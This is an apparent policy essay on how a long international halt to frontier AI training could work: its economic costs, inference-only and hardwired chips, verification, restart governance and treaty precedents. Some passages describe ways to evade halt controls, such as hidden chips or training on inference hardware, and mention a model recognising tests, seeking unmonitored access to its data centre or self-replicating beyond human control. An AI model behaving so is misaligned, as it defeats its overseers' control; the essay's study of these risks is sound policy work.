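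Investors who paid for a company's expected growth would be worse off even if a halt did not reduce its current profits. A simple formula values a company at its yearly profit divided by the difference between the return investors require and the rate at which they expect profits to grow. If they require 10 per cent and expect growth of 7 per cent, they will pay 33 times the yearly profit. If a halt lowers expected growth to 2 per cent, they will pay 12.5 times, and the company's value falls by more than 60 per cent.

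### Who would lose first

Nvidia and other chip makers would lose orders soon after a halt began, as would their suppliers, including TSMC and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory. Construction firms and makers of cooling and power equipment would lose business next, as data-centre owners cancelled projects. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, already opposes even a slowdown. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that Huang advised developers to "run as fast as you can" on the same day that Amodei repeated his call for a slowdown.

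Lenders who accepted chips as security could lose money too. Suppose a company borrows $80 million to buy $100 million of chips, and has repaid $10 million when the halt begins. If the chips are then worth only $40 million and the company fails, the lender recovers only about $40 million of the $70 million it is owed. Many ordinary savers would also lose money, because pension and index funds hold shares in the big technology companies.

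The largest buyers of chips are in a better position than the sellers. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft would have to write off some data centres, but they have other businesses and would keep the money they had planned to spend on new ones. They could eventually spend it on something else, but chip engineers and electricians might be out of work in the meantime.

Firms that only use AI would lose the least. A hospital or law firm could keep its current software, and workers whose jobs the next models would have automated might gain from the delay.

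### What the world would forgo

The loss of investment would be sharpest at the start, but the loss from not having better AI would grow every year. If new models would have raised annual economic growth from 2 to 3 per cent, going without them would leave the economy about 9 per cent smaller after ten years. If they would have raised growth to 7 per cent, it would be 38 per cent smaller. Nobody knows which of these is nearer the truth. Plan A describes a future in which the economy grows by 85 per cent a year, which would make any loss on data centres trivial by comparison.

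Better AI might also bring cures for diseases, which is why Bostrom measures the harm of delay in lives lost. Mint reports that OpenAI has released 722 manuscripts claiming to solve 377 previously unresolved questions in mathematics. People could still use the models that produced such work if regulators approved them, but not their successors.

A halt would only delay some of these economic gains. A medicine that arrives ten years late still helps everyone who is alive to take it. Continued development might not produce smooth growth, because a serious accident or sudden mass unemployment would also harm the economy.

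Any estimate of the total cost would depend on assumptions about all of this. Barry Eichengreen, an economist at Berkeley, co-wrote the October proposal for an inference-only chip plan. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an op-ed about the plan by Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and Holliday, gives no figure for its cost. According to Nautilus, Fithian and Holliday argue that the plan would not crash the American economy.

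### The hardwired pause

The plan is meant to keep as much of the AI economy as possible while stopping the training of new frontier models. Factories would switch to making inference-only chips. Once these were plentiful, owners would retire their old chips so that nobody could use them to restart the race. Eichengreen and colleagues think the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training methods improve.

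The full ten years would require both the United States and China to take part. Fithian told Nautilus that if either country refused, other countries could still slow it down by withholding parts of the chip supply chain, but stopping a superpower against its will would be much harder.

The plan would also limit the compute overhang, because a stock of inference-only chips would be of little use for training when the pause ended. Chip makers could still sell those chips during the pause.

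### What a chip needs for training

To answer a question, a chip passes the text through the model layer by layer, multiplying numbers by the model's weights. It reads the weights without changing them and can discard most intermediate results as it goes.

Training starts with the same calculation. The chip then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and the chip has to store the forward pass's intermediate results until the backward pass is done.

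Training therefore needs much more memory than running a model. A common method uses about 16 bytes for every weight, to store the weight, a more precise copy, the latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections. For a model with 8 billion weights, that comes to 128 gigabytes, before counting intermediate results. A chip that only runs the model can often store each weight in half a byte, or 4 gigabytes in all.

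A designer could make a chip impractical for training by leaving out the ability to change weights, restricting its memory or slowing its connections to other chips. But training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so a flexible chip sold for inference may also be able to train models. Scher and Thiergart warn that engineers could repurpose some current inference chips without much effort, and they cite a blog post that describes doing this with Amazon's Inferentia. They think some other chips may already be unsuitable for training because those chips perform operations in a fixed order.

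### How to build a model into a chip

The most restrictive chip design can run only one model. Taalas, a startup in Toronto, makes a chip called the HC1 that contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. The factory builds the weights into the pattern of transistors, so software cannot replace them with another model's.

Taalas did this to save energy. Ordinary AI chips use about 90 per cent of their energy to move data, mostly because they have to keep fetching weights from memory, which the HC1 doesn't have to do. Taalas says the HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second for a single user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, while drawing about 200 watts. AI Central's *Hardwired* notes that nobody had published independent tests of these figures.

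The HC1 is close to the largest chip that factories normally print, and it holds only 8 billion weights. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 of these chips. Getting them to work together quickly and reliably is a harder engineering problem than making one chip for a small model.

Few companies want chips designed for a single model today, because models go out of date so fast. Suppose a company spends $100 million designing and making chips for one model, and they save it $5 million a month in running costs. If a better model replaces this one after eight months, the company loses $60 million. If the model stays in use for five years, the company gains $200 million. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends custom chips for large, stable inference workloads and general-purpose chips for training and more varied work.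 A pause on new models would make many more workloads stable.

The disadvantage is that nobody can repair a model whose weights are fixed. If users found a way to make it help with cyberattacks, its developer could filter the answers but could not retrain it. The HC1 has a small rewritable memory for adapters, which are extra weights that change how the model behaves. Adapters would allow some repairs, but they could also let a user undo the model's safety training. By 2035, a model built into a chip in 2028 would also be out of date unless it looked up newer information.

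### Exceptions for science

Some useful research requires training new models. Eichengreen and colleagues suggest that countries could set up "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers would use training-capable chips for work declared in advance and carried out openly. A team that wanted to predict how proteins bind to drugs, for example, could describe its model and data, train the model on the preserve's chips under supervision, and take home a model that makes only those predictions.

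Barnett and Scher expect the list of activities permitted during a halt to grow as researchers understand AI better. Researchers could also use preserves for alignment research.

The main difficulty is deciding how large a preserve should be. A small one would be safer but would make scientists wait longer for their results, while a large one would tempt the host country to seize it if the agreement broke down. If a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ operations to train, a preserve with 10,000 H100s would leave other governments about three years to respond, and one with a million would leave them 12 days.

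### Whether the new chips would arrive in time

In their review of verification methods, Scher and Thiergart estimated that inference-only manufacturing would take one to four years to develop. How much this matters depends on how long existing chips last. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* reports estimates of one to three years, partly because heavy use wears chips out and newer ones make them uncompetitive.

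Suppose a third of today's chips fail each year and factories make no replacements until the new design is ready. After two years, only a third of the chips would be left. In the Larsen and Dean example, the remaining chips would still be enough for today's customers and safeguards, which use 23 per cent of the compute, because the company would no longer need chips for research. Customers would begin to run short of compute a few months later. If today's chips all failed steadily over one year instead, the shortage would begin after about nine months.

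The real situation is probably better than this, because many of the world's AI chips are new and a halt would remove one reason to replace them, since no faster training chips would appear. But if the new design took four years, governments would have to either ration AI or let factories keep making training-capable chips under supervision, which would add to the stock governments were trying to retire.

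Wear would help phase out only chips that were in use. Someone planning to cheat could store chips in a warehouse, where they would age much more slowly, so inspectors would have to collect or destroy old chips rather than wait for them to fail.

### Whether the old chips would matter

Fithian is not very worried about hidden chips. He told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and that China has less AI hardware in total than OpenAI. Most owners have also declared their chips to the tax authorities, since they would otherwise lose large deductions. A cheat would need an enormous number of chips and would have to convince everyone for months that the chips were being used for something else.

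This argument holds up well for the first few years. After that, its strength depends on how fast methods improve. The table shows how many chips a cheater would need to repeat Astra's training in the same time, starting from 100,000. The second column assumes that methods improve threefold a year, and the third assumes that each improvement takes twice as long to find.

| Years into the pause | Chips needed at the current rate of progress | Chips needed at half that rate |
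|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,700 | 19,000 |
| 5 | 410 | 6,400 |
| 10 | 2 | 410 |

Two chips are unlikely to be enough in practice, because progress could slow long before it reaches that point. Going well beyond Astra would also take more computing power than repeating it. But around a million chips may be unaccounted for, so even with the new chips, a ten-year pause would need either a very thorough chip census or strict limits on research into better methods.

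### Training that relies on inference

Holliday says that AI systems couldn't improve themselves by training new models on inference-only chips. That is true of a complete training run, but such chips could do part of the work of reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, which is inference, and then the developer adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that succeeded. IFP's *the h20 problem* says inference has become central to training and fine-tuning. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* makes a similar point in arguing that the United States should not sell China chips that are good at inference.

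A company could make the attempts on its legal inference-only chips and do the rest of such a run on a small hidden stock of forbidden chips. If the attempts account for 80 per cent of the computing, it would need only a fifth as many forbidden chips as it would for the whole run.

How well this works depends on the type of chip. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the model, so the company has to load new weights into the chips that run the model's attempts. Chips with fixed weights can't load them, and programmable chips could be designed to run only models that regulators have approved. If a chip has rewritable adapters, though, a company could train those and leave the main weights alone. Locking the adapters would close this gap, but developers could then no longer use them for repairs.

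Even a completely fixed model could write examples for training another model elsewhere, or help researchers find more efficient methods.

People can also get more out of a model without further training. If it solves a difficult problem once in 20 attempts, and software can check the answers, 100 attempts give a better than 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists this among several ways to get frontier-level performance from models whose training fell below legal thresholds, along with longer reasoning and software that lets a model act as an agent. The method is limited because many answers are hard to check and a model may never solve some problems, but cheap, fast inference would make it much more common.

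Fixing existing models into chips is good for the economy, because businesses would get better results from the models they already had, but it is bad for safety if the models can do harm. A government that fixed Astra into millions of chips would make Astra's hacking ability cheaper to use, so it might have to choose a weaker model or keep the chips in data centres where somebody could monitor them.

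### How to keep the losers from ending it

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. Most of them would gain a little safety from a halt and rarely think about it, but a chip maker that lost most of its orders would have reason to lobby against it every year. To last through several elections, a halt would need to give such companies another way to make money.

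Orders for inference-only chips could offset some of the chip industry's losses. Governments might let owners exchange old chips for new ones at a subsidised price, which would guarantee sales for Nvidia and TSMC and bring in old chips for destruction. This support would matter most for Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose companies would bear large losses and whose governments would have to help enforce the controls. Memory makers might need separate help, because an inference-only chip like the HC1 uses no high-bandwidth memory.

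Governments could also buy the old chips. At the 2025 price of H100s, the world's 20 million or so frontier AI chips would have cost about $630 billion new. This estimate is very rough, since the chips differ and used ones are worth less, but it is less than the four cloud companies are investing this year. Compensating shareholders for the growth they had expected would cost far more, and it would be less justified because they knew they were taking a risk.

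An orderly write-down would give owners time to use the chips they had already bought. The government could let them run inference on old chips for several years under supervision, and banks could extend loans to match. But the government would have to stop new production at once, because if it announced that sales of training-capable chips would end in two years, companies would spend those two years stockpiling them.

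Other countries would need a reason to join a halt. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, proposes that only states with certified regulation of frontier AI should be allowed to import advanced chips, which they would want for training and large-scale inference. Under a long halt, inference would be the only incentive left to offer. Barnett and Scher ask whether secure inference chips could give people worldwide physical access to safe AI. If so, a country such as Kenya or Brazil could run the best approved models in its own data centres without needing an American company's permission or gaining the means to train a rival model.

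During a hardwired pause, nobody could enter the market with a better model, so the developers of approved models could charge high prices and become what Mint's English version of the op-ed calls "privileged monopolists". Regulators could cap their prices or make them license their models to competitors. Otherwise, customers would have a reason to want the pause to end, and the developers would have a reason to prolong it even after it was safe to lift.

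Eichengreen and colleagues argue that governments would keep such an agreement because they are in a repeated game, where a country may gain less by cheating today than it would lose if all future cooperation ended. Suppose a country values the pause at 1 a year, discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, and would gain 5 once by cheating. At the start of a ten-year pause, the remaining cooperation is worth 6.1, so the country does better to comply. With two years left, it is worth only 1.7, so the country would do better to cheat, unless it had too little time to gain a lead before everyone else resumed. A fixed end date could therefore weaken the pause well before that date if the countries had not agreed on what would follow.

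## Who would run a long halt and decide when it ends

A ten-year halt would need people to manage it throughout. Officials would have to lower the training limit as methods improved, settle disputes about suspicious data centres, and decide whether a hospital could exceed the limit to train a diagnostic model. Eventually they would have to judge whether researchers knew enough about alignment for companies to build more capable systems. Existing rules for stopping AI contain almost nothing about how to restart it in stages as evidence comes in, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI systems.

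### Two governments, many governments or the public

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the head of the technical body would serve for four years, renewable once, though the Executive Council (the United States and China) could dismiss them early. The technical body could test models that members had trained within the limits, and propose tighter limits if those models were more capable than expected. All members would meet to review the treaty every three years, instead of every five as under the nuclear and biological weapons treaties, because Scher and colleagues think AI changes too quickly for a five-year interval.

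Neither government could weaken the treaty alone, because both must agree to any lasting change. But if they disagreed, the limits would stay the same and become too loose as methods improved. To prevent this, the training limit could fall by two-thirds each year, matching a threefold yearly improvement in methods, unless both governments voted to keep it unchanged.

Two governments can act faster than two hundred, but other countries would have little say in rules they had to follow. For example, China could block an Indian company's medium-sized training run for reasons unrelated to safety.

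An agency with more members could spread this power among them. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has nearly 200 members. If they can't all agree on tighter limits for a listed chemical, a large enough majority can impose the change on everyone. An AI agency with similar rules could update its limits even if one member objected. But the United States and China would probably refuse to let other countries outvote them on when to resume, because that decision could determine which of them led in AI afterwards. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that the treaty could name a smaller group of members whose agreement would be enough to move to the next phase.

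The required majority could also depend on the decision. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) discusses a single project to build AGI, supervised by a board with legal authority from Congress. The board would make minor, reversible decisions by simple majority but need a larger majority for decisions it might be unable to undo. Any worried employee could trigger a short halt, but engineers would have to convince the board to let training resume. An agency running an international halt could likewise let a few members tighten a limit but require nearly all members to agree before loosening it.

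Another proposal would involve the public directly. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay by the political scientist Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, argues for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and governments. Members of a citizens' assembly are ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations. Ireland held one before its 2018 referendum on abortion.

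Landemore and Tang, like Carlsmith, compare the AI race to a stag hunt. They argue that each rival needs evidence that the others are waiting, and a witness every side believes. Evaluators who work for the companies and apply risk thresholds the companies chose are unlikely to reassure a rival government.

An assembly would be well suited to deciding how much risk people should accept in return for better medicines. It could help establish whether a restart had the strong public support required by the October 2025 statement. But its members would need experts to assess whether a company's safety measures worked, and those experts would need access to the company's secrets. Governments could ignore the assembly's decision, and China's leaders are unlikely to let an assembly settle a question of national security.

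### Why approval to resume is harder between rivals

Approval to resume is a decision, under agreed standards, that a next step of development is safe enough to take. Within one country, a company could apply for it by submitting a safety case, which is a detailed argument, with evidence, that a system won't cause serious harm. If Anthropic wanted to train a much larger model, for example, it would show a government regulator its training plan, how smaller versions had behaved in tests, and what its staff would do if the new model misbehaved. The regulator would keep all this secret from competitors such as OpenAI, so companies could protect their methods and continue to compete. It would also have no AI model of its own to improve. Carlsmith compares this arrangement to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft without building any.

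This is much harder to arrange between the United States and China. If an international agency employed Chinese reviewers, American officials would assume that anything those reviewers read would reach Beijing, and Chinese officials would have the same fear about American reviewers. The evidence that a step is safe could also help a secret project catch up, which could shorten the halt for everyone. At the threefold rate of progress, a violator with a tenth of the frontier's compute could catch up with a halted leader in 2.1 years, or in 1.1 years if it learned from a safety case how to cut the computing needed by two-thirds.

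Plan A would avoid this problem by making research public, so that inspectors would have few secrets to steal. MIRI's draft is less open. Its technical body would pass everything it received about declared training runs, unfiltered, to the United States and China, but countries could not normally use each other's models. The leading country would lose the most from such openness. Gan adds that when two rivals are equally capable, each has less time to respond if the other secretly moves ahead. The agreement would then hold only if a country that cheated needed a long lead before it could do anything decisive.

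Governments could instead approve no new models, so no one would have to reveal how the next one worked. This is the simplest rule to write, and Carlsmith accepts that it might be worth adopting, at least at first, if the danger were extreme and anything more complicated proved unworkable. But he thinks governments are less likely to join a halt with no plan for ending it. They would also lose the benefits of any system that researchers learned to make safe. If the halt collapsed, companies would resume with no agreed standards.

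It might be possible to check a safety case without revealing it. Both countries could design a set of tests and run them on a sealed computer that reported only whether the model had passed. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and international experts worked on similar devices for nuclear inspections, which would confirm that a container held weapons plutonium without revealing the details of the warhead. They built prototypes but never put them into regular use.

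A sealed test is only useful if people know in advance what to test for. Engineers can measure plutonium, but they have no comparable test for whether an AI will stay honest once it is more capable. A reviewer may need to ask why a company chose one training method or dropped a safety measure, and the company wants to keep those answers secret. Each government would also worry that the other had tampered with the computer running the test.

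Reviewers from neutral countries could ask those questions. They could work at a secure site and face prison for leaking, as inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency can. But few people outside the United States and China have built a frontier model, and both governments would try to recruit or bribe any who became reviewers. A supposedly neutral country might also depend on one of the two for defence or chips.

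Finally, one coalition could approve its own development and forbid everyone else's. It would not need to show its rivals anything, but it would have to force them to accept the arrangement and would then have great power over them. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems might help with verification or that someone will devise a better arrangement, but he thinks this problem could seriously obstruct cooperation.

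Safety research may be easier to manage than safety cases. If each company had to convince reviewers that its own system was safe, it could keep some safety findings private, though the field would learn faster if it published them all.

### What would count as safe enough

Earlier treaties give little guidance on when a halt should end. Finke examined nine international agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none defines when it has achieved its purpose and should end. They mostly cover what happens if a country wants to leave early.

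A good condition should match the real danger, be easy to verify and leave governments some freedom to change their minds. Finke's ratings show that meeting all three requirements is hard.

| When the limits would be relaxed | Tracks the real danger | Easy to verify | Leaves governments free |
|---|---|---|---|
| When all parties agree, with no stated condition | Medium | High | Low |
| After a fixed time | Low | High | Medium |
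| After a period without serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| When a single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| When safety research and society's defences are ready | High | Medium | Medium |

The rating for incidents seems generous. During a halt, most incidents would involve older models, so a few quiet years would reveal little about more capable ones. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could also cause incidents on purpose.

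Ending a halt based on readiness comes closest to what people care about, but somebody has to define readiness. Finke considers asking a council of experts to compare the chance of catastrophe over, say, 25 years with and without the agreement. Governments might reject the council's answer because they were more or less cautious than the experts, or because they cared more about unemployment than extinction. The council could instead answer narrower questions, such as whether engineers had proved that a type of AI would never produce certain harmful outputs. Many developers think such proofs are unattainable for useful systems.

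A practical test can also mislead. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get past an AI system's defences. They often succeeded on individual questions, but nobody got harmful answers to all ten. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people managed it within five days. A regulator that had seen only the first result might have approved the system too soon.

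Finke recommends that governments wait until they know more before deciding when to end a halt. The halt would start at once and last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for resuming, which would have to cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or end it.

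### How a halt could become permanent by default

A halt without an end date can continue for years after it has stopped being useful. Suppose that researchers solve alignment, but a restart needs the approval of the American government, the Chinese government, an expert council and a citizens' assembly. If each independently has a 70 per cent chance of saying yes at each review, all four will say yes only 24 per cent of the time. With a review every three years, approval would take more than 12 years on average.

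Some of them might also have reasons to refuse that have little to do with safety. A government that expected to lose the race after a restart would prefer to continue the halt. People would blame officials for approving a restart that led to disaster, but few would blame them for a cure that went undiscovered because the halt continued.

The standard could be impossible to meet. Statisticians need about 30,000 tests without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 tries. Developers can run that many tests for ordinary mistakes, but nobody can run that many realistic tests of whether a superintelligence would seize power, and a capable model might recognise the tests. If governments demanded that kind of certainty, the halt would never end, even if nobody had voted to make it permanent. Carlsmith thinks each decision should instead weigh the benefits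 of further delay against its drawbacks.

Finke's plan carries the opposite risk. Extending the halt would require agreement, so a single government that refused could apparently let it expire while alignment was still unsolved. Companies might also spend the fifth year preparing to race. The default therefore matters a great deal, because if governments fail to decide, MIRI's draft would continue the halt and Finke's would probably end it.

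Governments could reduce both dangers by resuming in small steps. Finke imagines raising the limit gradually instead of abolishing it. Officials might raise MIRI's main limit from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁴ operations, study the resulting models for a year, and lower the limit again if they found something alarming. They could accept somewhat weaker evidence for a small step than for a large one. The approach fails if a step produces a model that nobody can control.

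Carlsmith would also let the standard depend on how well the halt was working. If a secret project was about to build a dangerous system, waiting for better evidence might let that project finish first. This makes sense if the secret project is real. But companies that wanted to resume would have an incentive to exaggerate the threat, so officials would need good intelligence before lowering the standard.

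### Who would control AI during a halt

Governments could abuse their powers to track chips and researchers, but Carlsmith worries more about control of AI itself. No neutral authority governs both the United States and China, so the governments that enforced a halt might also build the AI that came after it.

A long halt could happen if countries merged their AI programmes into one international project, or if one country became powerful enough to force everyone else to stop. Either way, whoever enforced the halt would be far ahead when it ended. Finke adds that a global project could become more powerful than some of the countries that created it. If the treaty required a particular country to join the project before the limits could be relaxed, that country could demand favours in return for joining.

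MIRI warns that unrestrained development could concentrate power just as much. A government might take an aligned superintelligence from the company that built it and use it to dominate other countries. Carlsmith points out that governments might join a halt for this reason even if they doubted that AI could escape human control. A halt would also give legislators time to decide who should control such a system.

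How much power a halt gives the people who run it depends on what it requires. Inspectors who count chips and leave them with their owners gain far less power than a single project that takes over all advanced AI. Carlsmith suggests spreading oversight across independent bodies, adding sunset clauses (which end a power on a set date unless legislators renew it) and requiring transparency.

These safeguards would have drawbacks. If one body monitored chips, another judged safety cases and neither ran any AI projects, the whole system would be harder to abuse, but every extra body with a veto would make it harder to resume development. A sunset clause that covered the whole halt would give companies a date to prepare for. It would be safer to let only the most intrusive powers expire, such as monitoring researchers' jobs, while the limits on training remained. Officials could publish their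 votes and reasons, but they could not publish a safety case that explained how to build a better model, so the public would have to trust someone else's account of some of the most important evidence.

### What has kept earlier restraint in place

Governments have considered or started more than 30 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, which counts against the assumption people often make that somebody will build any technology that is powerful enough. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up weapons designed to spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Such cases are easy to overlook because weapons that nobody built leave little trace.

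These abandoned projects don't show that AI would be easy to stop. Governments often dropped them because they were expensive, looked unlikely to work or lost a bureaucratic fight. Many would have earned nothing until they were finished, and a single ministry could cancel them. AI companies earn money from each new model, and no single ministry can cancel all their work.

Biologists halted some of their own experiments with recombined DNA in July 1974, but the full pause lasted only about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Scientists there agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated danger. They continued to forbid the riskiest experiments, such as copying genes for toxins.

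The pause held because it was short, relatively few laboratories could do the work, and most of them depended on public grants. It is a useful model for resuming in stages. But the biologists had no investors who stood to lose billions of dollars, and they could keep a dangerous organism in a sealed laboratory, whereas nobody knows how to contain a superintelligence.

The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted much longer. It took effect in 1975, has no end date and now has 189 members, none of which has formally withdrawn. It has survived partly because most people find these weapons abhorrent and armies find them hard to use. The United States renounced them in 1969, before there was a treaty.

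The treaty also survived the secret Soviet weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin later admitted, because that programme never led to a catastrophic attack. An AI halt might not survive one successful violation, since a single uncontrolled superintelligence could cause the disaster the halt was meant to prevent. AI is also far more useful in peacetime than a biological weapon.

The Montreal Protocol is a more encouraging example. Governments signed a general agreement in Vienna in 1985 that committed them to research but required no specific cuts. The Protocol added binding limits two years later. No country has left in the almost four decades since. Chemical companies found substitutes, members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change.

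Finke's five-year plan borrows from this history by leaving the hardest questions for later. But the ozone layer was thinning slowly enough for governments to do research before imposing limits, whereas AI improves so fast that Finke would impose the limits first. A substitute for general-purpose AI would also be harder to find than one for a refrigerant, although specialised models could do some of the same jobs.

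### Surviving elections

A ten-year halt would last through at least two American presidential elections. If there were a one in ten chance that the United States would leave after each election, the halt would have an 81 per cent chance of surviving both. Over 30 years and seven elections, that chance would fall to 48 per cent. Neither figure accounts for changes of leadership in China.

The United States has often changed its mind about international agreements. In 2002, President George W. Bush left the 30-year-old treaty limiting missile defences, which had no end date. Under successive presidents, the country joined the Paris climate agreement, left it, rejoined, and then gave notice again that it would leave. It also abandoned the Iran nuclear deal.

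One remedy is to forbid early withdrawal. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships and made its members scrap dozens of them, barred any country from leaving for about 14 years. Several members broke the rules or found ways around them, but the treaty lasted until the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice. Finke considers the treaty successful enough to justify leaving a withdrawal clause out of an AI agreement, if every country capable of frontier AI has joined.

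If some countries have not joined, Finke would let members leave with four months' notice, because someone has built a frontier data centre in roughly that time. Members could then respond if an outsider began to catch up. MIRI's draft requires a year's notice and the surrender of large chip clusters, which would make leaving much less attractive but might also discourage countries from joining.

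Congress could also write the limits into American law, so a president who left the treaty would still need legislators to repeal them. Legislators would be more reluctant to repeal the limits if voters supported the halt. Finke thinks public support for limiting AI development is plausible in the United States and Britain, and two thirds of Americans already say AI is moving too fast. But someone who wants slower progress may still be unwilling to go ten years without a better model. Most other countries have little polling on the question.

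## What would have to be prepared in advance

A government that rejects a long halt today might want one later, after a serious accident or a sudden jump in what AI can do. The fourth position on restraint is that governments can put off that decision only if they start preparing now. Otherwise they may no longer be able to stop AI development when they want to.

The case for preparing early is that a government that never needs a halt will have wasted only some money and diplomatic effort, while one that needs a halt and hasn't prepared may have to switch off most of its AI chips, or may be unable to stop development at all. Barnett and Scher think it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to be able to stop AI development in a coordinated way if it ever decides to. They add that their "Off Switch" would help governments deal with terrorism and international instability, so people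 who doubt that AI will escape human control have reasons to want it too.

Some people who oppose a long halt, or have no view on it, also want the option. In June 2026 Anthropic, whose chief executive opposes a long halt, argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause. In July "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter to the US government from more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, asked for help developing tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as the AI Futures Project quotes it. Someone could sign the letter without wanting to use the tools yet.

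### How governments could lose the choice

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes 15 developments that could take away governments' option to forgo further frontier AI development. Barnett considers the option open if governments could impose strong enough restrictions once they believed further development was too dangerous. He has in mind the restrictions in MIRI's draft treaty, so these developments are ways that treaty could become unworkable.

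The preparations needed depend heavily on whether anyone has yet trained what Barnett calls a "catastrophically dangerous" model, meaning one that could cause a catastrophe, greatly help to build another model that could, or be modified to do either. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. A government also could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy, because training leaves copies on many chips and the weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

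| What could go wrong | Can governments reverse it? | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| They can't find existing chips | With difficulty | Most computing power is in a few large data centres, but smuggling and legal sales are spreading chips |
| They can't track new chips | With difficulty | A few factories make nearly all of them |
| Someone defeats the monitoring of chips | Yes | Monitoring tools are at an early stage |
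| Developers train models across many small clusters | With difficulty | Large companies and small groups keep publishing better methods |
| Better algorithms reduce the compute needed | Almost impossible | Estimates range from threefold to 60-fold a year |
| A new kind of AI needs far less compute, or longer reasoning makes existing models dangerous | Almost impossible | Reasoning models already gain from running longer; a wholly new kind is more speculative |
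| Limits on research fail | With difficulty | Few people can advance the frontier, but companies are racing to automate their work |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible | Barnett thinks this could happen soon |
| Its weights leak or a developer publishes them | Almost impossible | Such a model could probably run on an unmonitored cluster |
| A dangerous model spreads and survives without human help | Almost impossible | A risk from future systems |
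| Society comes to depend on AI progress | With difficulty | Large investments already assume that progress will continue |
| AI companies gain too much influence | Yes | They already lobby against regulation |
| States refuse inspections | Yes | Leaders are unlikely to accept them today |
| Nobody will enforce the rules | Yes | Leaders may be unwilling to threaten force |
| War, or more countries at the frontier, makes agreement harder | With difficulty | The United States and China still dominate |

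The entries governments can reverse are mostly political. A president who refuses inspections this year may accept them after an accident next year, but nobody can withdraw a training method once thousands of engineers have read it. This is the strongest reason to start technical preparations before leaders want a halt.

The developments also make each other worse. If better algorithms let a small cluster train a dangerous model, inspectors have to watch small clusters too. That is more intrusive, so governments are more likely to refuse inspections altogether.

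A dangerous model that could copy itself and obtain its own computing power might be the hardest to deal with. Barnett cites a study by the research organisation RAND on how governments might stop such a model. The study considers shutting down the global internet, or using electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disable electronics on the ground. Even these measures might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded.

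Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are. Researchers can't say how many scattered chips would be too many, or predict before training what a model will be able to do. He concludes that governments should act early, since a clear warning might come too late. But that reasoning would apply in any year and to any precaution, however burdensome, so it is a good argument for steps that impose little burden but a weaker one for more demanding steps.

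He recommends that governments track existing chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to monitor what chips are doing, follow what AI systems can do, and talk to each other, especially the United States and China. He expects this to cost relatively little. The same measures would help a government that only wanted to slow AI down or steer it towards safer methods, though they would be less useful to one that relied on lawsuits and companies' own reports.

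None of the five preparations slows research, which limits what they can achieve. Even if a register found nine-tenths of the missing chips, methods that improve threefold a year would, in about two years, let the tenth still missing do as much as all of the missing chips could today. Preparation can keep a long pause possible for a while, but keeping it possible for longer would require limits on AI development itself.

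### Emergency plans and treaty text

The cheapest steps require little more than the time of officials and researchers. One is an emergency plan, which would set out who can order a stop, which data centres they would stop first and what evidence they would need. Scher and colleagues include incident planning among the measures the US government could begin today. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies prepare for particular events, such as a training run producing a much more capable model than expected, or a model trying to get unmonitored access to its own data centre.

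A government could probably write a first plan within months and then rehearse it. The plan would be useful in any serious AI accident, even if nobody wanted a halt. OpenAI has a rule for pausing its work after a security alert, but that rule doesn't cover what a president should do when several companies have the same problem.

A draft treaty can save time in a crisis because negotiators start with a text to argue over. MIRI published its draft in November 2025 and didn't need any government's permission to do so. Officials could use parts of the draft, such as the protections for whistleblowers, in smaller agreements. But someone has to update the limits it sets as algorithms improve.

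### Talks between the United States and China

Scher and colleagues outline six stages by which talks could lead to a treaty. They present these as one possible path, not a recommendation, and give no dates.

In the first stage, the two leaders would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, financial systems or elections. Both countries would start tracking chips and researching verification. In the second stage, officials would set up secure lines to each other and give notice of very large training runs. Each year they would tell each other in confidence what their most consequential AI systems were for, what hardware ran them and where the data centres were, but would not hand over weights or algorithms.

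In the third stage they would negotiate limits and test inspections, and in the fourth the treaty would take effect. Researchers would then use the halt to work on alignment and other problems. The last stage would be to build superintelligence safely.

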